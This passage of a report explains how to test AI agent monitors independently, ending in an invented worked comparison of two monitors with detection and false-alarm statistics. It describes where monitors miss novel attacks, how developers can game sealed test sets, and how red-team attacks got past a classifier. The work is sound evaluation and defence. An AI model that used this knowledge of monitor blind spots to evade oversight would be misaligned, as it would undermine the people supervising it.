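Vendors can also move to a different examiner. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by SE Labs. A lab that knows its clients can leave may hesitate to make its tests harder, though the vendors' move doesn't mean that the new programme is easier.

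### Publishing the test cases or keeping them secret

If a tester publishes the attacks, anyone can check the labels and repeat the test. But developers can then train their monitors on those attacks, so they no longer count as unseen in later tests. If the tester keeps the attacks secret, readers have to trust a score they can't check, which was Harley's complaint about the Consumer Reports viruses.

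AMTSO leans towards openness, at least with vendors. It advises testers to use samples that they can either hand over for checking or support with adequate evidence shown to vendors. Antivirus testers can easily replace the samples they share because new malware is plentiful, but someone testing an AI monitor may have spent months collecting 300 attacks.

One defence against gaming is a sealed set of test cases, which the tester never publishes. The tester should run the monitor on their own machines where possible, since a company that hosts the monitor would receive the transcripts. The tester can publish a hash of the whole set before the test, so that they can later prove they didn't swap any cases after seeing the results. An independent reviewer can read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and report how many labels were wrong.

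A sealed test set becomes less reliable with use, because developers can learn a little about it from each published score. A developer who submits 20 versions of a monitor and keeps the one with the best score is tuning it to the sealed set, even without reading any transcripts. The tester can limit each developer to one submission per round. If a developer disputes a score and wants to see the attacks its monitor missed, the tester can show them but should then retire them from the set.

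Another solution is to publish the cases after a delay. The tester runs all the monitors, releases the scores, and publishes the transcripts perhaps three months later. Outsiders can then check the published cases, and all developers get them at the same time. But outsiders may find labelling errors only after customers have chosen a monitor, so the tester has to be willing to correct old scores. Transcripts that contain private data or working methods of attack should stay sealed permanently.

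A tester who publishes everything needs a new set of attacks for each round, which can be expensive. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). That test measures what AI models can do, but a tester who wanted realistic new attacks on monitored systems could face similar costs.

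Fresh attack sets also make rounds hard to compare, because one set may be harder than another. The tester can correct for this by running the previous round's monitor, unchanged, on the new attacks. Suppose last year's monitor caught 80% of last year's attacks but catches only 70% of this year's, while the new version catches 85% of this year's. Comparing the published scores would suggest that the monitor improved by 5 points, but on the same attacks the new version is 15 points better.

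A tester could combine these methods by collecting 300 attacks each year, publishing 200 of them after the delay, and keeping 100 sealed to check whether later monitors do unusually well on the published ones. If a new monitor catches 95% of the published attacks but only 70% of similar sealed attacks from the same year, its developers have probably trained it on the published ones.

### Who tests AI monitors now

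Anyone can download a public classifier such as Llama Guard and test it, as Young did with ten of them. But developers do most of the testing of the monitors that AI companies run on their own agents, and GovAI found that outsiders couldn't judge this monitoring from what the companies had published. NSS Labs could get hold of CrowdStrike's Falcon without the company's help, but outside testers can't buy a company's internal monitor from a reseller.

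Outside testers therefore need the company's permission, and their experience testing AI models suggests how that may limit them. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

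Such limits would seriously hamper a test of false alarms. A tester might run 200,000 benign transcripts to set a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate and then check it. At 10,000 a day, that would take 20 days. A tester with only five days could run 50,000, or might have to rely on the company's own false alarm figure.

A public body could hold test data that developers never see. According to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas. The same arrangement would suit monitors if companies were willing to submit them.

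A protocol for testing monitors could borrow much from AMTSO's, including its rules on funding, conflicts of interest and special test versions. The notice period would need more thought, because human reviewers may pay closer attention when they know a test is coming. AMTSO lets testers announce a range of up to three months instead of an exact start date, which would help because reviewers can't easily stay on guard that long.

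An AI company can also hire an outside auditor, whose work might range from reading the company's own test results to planting new attacks in live traffic and counting how many reach a human reviewer. The contract has to settle what the auditor will do, who chooses the attacks, whether the auditor can see transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, and who decides what to publish. If the company decides what to publish, the public may see only the good results, as can happen with private antivirus tests. As a safeguard, the auditor could publish the miss rate and the false alarm rate in a form agreed before the test, with any redactions marked.

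## A complete test, worked through

A company runs AI agents that write and deploy software. The agents run 200,000 sessions a day, and the company's staff can read 200 alarms a day. The company wants to buy one of two monitors. Monitor A is a text classifier that its developer trained on a large collection of past attacks. Monitor B is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to look for harmful or dishonest actions. The company, both monitors and all their results are invented.

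### The question and the plan

The company's engineers can usually write a rule against a known attack within a day. They worry more about attacks whose aims nobody has thought of. So they mainly want to know which monitor catches more of those attacks when each is allowed to flag 0.1% of harmless sessions, or about 200 a day.

They hire an outside testing lab, which writes this question into its plan before running any tests. The lab will also compare the monitors on less novel attacks, but it won't make one of those comparisons the main result afterwards. With four comparisons to choose from, the largest gap is probably partly due to luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six language models on the same 1,497 questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis accounted for both the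 pairing of answers and the number of comparisons.

The lab publishes a hash of the plan so it can't quietly change the question later. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, did the same before testing AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. They predicted that if 2% of sessions contained attacks, most of the monitor's alarms would be false on two collections of agent transcripts. They reported that the prediction held when the monitor ran on a Llama model, but that when it ran on a Claude model, the results on one collection were too uncertain to confirm the prediction.

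### Sealed copies and new attacks

On 1 March 2026 the lab freezes both monitors. It stores monitor A's weights, code and filters. Monitor B uses a model on another company's servers, so the lab records the model's dated version, saves the prompt and settings, and has the monitor score 300 fixed transcripts, which it will score again on the day of the test. Every language model in either monitor came out before March. The lab also reruns some transcripts that customers' copies have already scored, in case either developer has supplied a version made specially for tests, which AMTSO calls a "golden sample".

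Over the next six months the lab collects 300 attacks that first appeared after the freeze. They belong to 60 families of five, with 15 families for each degree of novelty:

| Degree of novelty | Found families | Provoked families | Made families |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New family, known method | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| New method | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| New aim | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Even large companies have few found cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing a classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases and 5.7% of the synthetic ones. With 52 real cases, the true miss rate for that kind of action could be from about 9% to 30%. The lab includes provoked and made families at every degree so it can check whether a gap between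 degrees actually comes from a difference in sources.

While filling in a provenance record for each case, the lab finds a forum post from January that describes six of its candidate families, and replaces those families. Two labellers, a person and a language model unrelated to either monitor, then judge every case without seeing the scores. They agree closely (κ = 0.86). They can't settle 14 further cases, which the lab keeps apart from the 300. None of the 14 involves a new aim, so the main comparison doesn't depend on them.

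Just before the freeze, the lab had run both monitors on 100,000 ordinary sessions from February and set each monitor's threshold to flag 100 of them. Monitor B averages ten ratings per session, which gives it enough different scores to meet this target.

A rate of 0.1% per session is strict. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which would affect about 18% of harmless sessions with 50 calls if the mistakes were independent. Anthropic can tolerate this error rate because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, but in the invented company every alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

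### Results by degree of novelty

In September the lab runs both frozen monitors on the attacks:

| Degree of novelty | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| New variant | 72 of 75 (96%) | 68 of 75 (91%) |
| New family, known method | 68 of 75 (91%) | 66 of 75 (88%) |
| New method | 53 of 75 (71%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| New aim | 28 of 75 (37%) | 46 of 75 (61%) |
| All attacks | 221 of 300 (74%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |

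Monitor A does better on variants of known attacks, and monitor B does better on new methods and new aims. A buyer who saw only the last row would think B was slightly better all round.

A different mixture of attacks would reverse the ranking in the last row. If 90% were variants, 6% came from new families, 3% used new methods and 1% had new aims, the average would be 94% for A and 90% for B.

The ranking of real detectors can also reverse when tools are unfamiliar. Abbasi and colleagues compared a detector that reads the order of an agent's tool calls with a simpler one that counts them and adds features such as session length. With familiar tools, the order-based detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and the counting detector 0.879. When they hid all the tool names, the scores fell to 0.674 and 0.787. The two detectors scored the same when somewhere between a quarter and half of the calls used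 unfamiliar tools. A tester who put most of the new tools into the attacks with new aims could mistake a drop caused by the tools for difficulty with new aims. The lab avoided this by keeping the share of new tools about equal across the four degrees.

Monitor A leads on variants by only four attacks. The 95% interval for the gap, which accounts for attacks being grouped into families, runs from 8 points in B's favour to 19 points in A's, so the lead may well be due to chance.

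### Is B really better on new aims?

Monitor B caught more of these 75 attacks, but the company wants to know whether it would also catch more of the other attacks that could have been in the test. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

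For the wider population, the families matter. With a correlation of 0.5 within families of five, the design effect is 3, so the 75 attacks count as 25. An unpaired comparison then gives:

standard error for A = √(0.373 × 0.627 ÷ 25) = 9.7 points

standard error for B = √(0.613 × 0.387 ÷ 25) = 9.7 points

standard error of the gap = √(9.7² + 9.7²) = 13.7 points

95% interval = 24 ± 1.96 × 13.7 = −3 to +51 points

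The interval includes zero, so this comparison doesn't establish that B is better. If the lab had treated the 75 attacks as independent, it would have got an interval of 8 to 40 points and concluded that B was clearly better.

The lab could have seen this coming. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 24 points, the unpaired version is:

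effective number = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.234 + 0.237) ÷ 0.24² ≈ 64

The two numbers in the second bracket are the variances of a single score for A and for B. Multiplying by the design effect gives about 193 attacks, or 39 families of five. With 15 families, the chance of detecting the gap was only about 40%.

Using ten attacks per family instead of five would have raised the effective number of attacks only from 25 to 27. Doubling the number of families to 30 would have narrowed the interval to 5–43 points, if the detection rates had stayed the same.

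### What pairing adds

The plan calls for a paired comparison. Both monitors caught 24 of the attacks with new aims and both missed 25. Of the other 26, B alone caught 22 and A alone caught 4. If the 26 were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 1,900 tests of equally good monitors. That figure ignores the families, so the lab takes the difference for each one:

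| B's catches minus A's | Number of families |
|---|---|
| +4 | 2 |
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 2 |
| +1 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 |

The differences add up to 18, an average of 1.2 attacks per family of five. Their standard deviation is 1.70, so:

standard error = 1.70 ÷ √15 = 0.44

95% interval = 1.2 ± 2.14 × 0.44 = 0.26 to 2.14 attacks per family, or 5 to 43 points

This interval excludes zero. Pairing has narrowed it about as much as 15 extra families would have.

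The multiplier is 2.14 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only 15 families, and standard errors for grouped data tend to be too small when there are few groups. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which has 22 groups, says that simulation studies typically recommend a correction when there are fewer than 30. Its correction raised one p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

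That correction randomly flipped signs group by group, and the lab can do something similar by hand. If the monitors were equally good, each family's difference would be as likely to favour A as B. Ten families have a difference, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the signs. Of these, 13 give B a total lead of 18 or more, and another 13 give A a lead that large. The probability of such a lead for either monitor is therefore 26 ÷ 1,024, or 2.5%.

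The result only just passes the usual 5% limit. If the lab had looked at all four degrees and then picked this one, a simple correction would have lowered the limit to 5% ÷ 4 = 1.25%, and the result would have failed. The company can rely on it only because the lab named new aims as the main comparison in advance.

A more lopsided split would leave less room for doubt. Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Its classifier blocked 800 of the commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Luck can't explain that difference, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, they would form a few large families, and the result might not carry over to other commands.

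### Checking the false alarms

To check the thresholds, the lab runs both monitors on 30,000 ordinary sessions from after the freeze. Two people read every session that either monitor flags, in case it contains a real attack. Each monitor raises 30 false alarms, which is the 0.1% rate the lab intended.

CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, a table for small numbers of deaths, works for any rare and independent events. For 30 events, the factors are 0.675 and 1.428:

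30 × 0.675 ÷ 30,000 = 0.07%

30 × 1.428 ÷ 30,000 = 0.14%

At 200,000 sessions a day, that means about 135 to 285 false alarms. The company should plan for the possibility that its staff can't read them all.

False alarms can also come in groups. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) allows for this by resampling harmless sessions by the computer they came from, and attacks by type. Suppose monitor A's 30 false alarms came from ten users, three from each. The lab would have ten independent events, so the range would widen to 0.05% to 0.18%.

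Even though the two monitors raised the same number of false alarms in the test, one could raise up to about 1.7 times as many as the other in the long run, so some of monitor B's catches might come from a slightly looser threshold. To check, the lab tightens B's threshold until it flags only 18 of the 30,000 sessions. B still catches 42 of the 75 attacks with new aims, compared with A's 28.

The lab also tries 400 harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as authorised security tests. Monitor A flags 12 (3%) and monitor B flags 36 (9%), so a company with many security engineers among its customers might reasonably choose A. Harmless sessions that look suspicious can greatly reduce the share of reviewers' alarms that are real. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 12% of the alarms from one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors would be real if the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and 4% if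 they all looked suspicious.

### What the published report must state

Miller recommends giving the number of groups beside the number of questions, and AMTSO's protocol supports disclosing who had earlier access to the samples. For this test, the report should contain at least:

| Item | What the lab states |
|---|---|
| Monitors | Versions, freeze date of 1 March 2026, and hashes of the stored copies |
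| Plan | New aims as the main comparison, paired by family, and any later changes |
| Attacks | 300 in 60 families, by degree and source, with dates and earlier access |
| Labels | Definition of misbehaviour, κ of 0.86, and the 14 disputed cases |
| False alarms | 30 in 30,000 for each monitor (0.07% to 0.14%); 12 and 36 in 400 suspicious-looking sessions |
| Detection | Both monitors' results at each degree, with intervals that allow for families |
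| Main result | B ahead by 24 points on new aims (5 to 43) |
| Interests | Who paid, what else the lab sells to either developer, and who could dispute results |

The test supports the conclusion that monitor B is better than monitor A at catching attacks with new aims like those the lab collected, at about the same rate of false alarms on ordinary sessions.

It does not support the claim that B will catch 61% of future attacks with new aims. Even for attacks like the lab's, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 80%. The lab also provoked or made all 15 of those families, and real attackers may try other kinds of attack. Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an outside tester, designed to get past it, and Anthropic similarly warns readers not to take this as the miss rate on real traffic.
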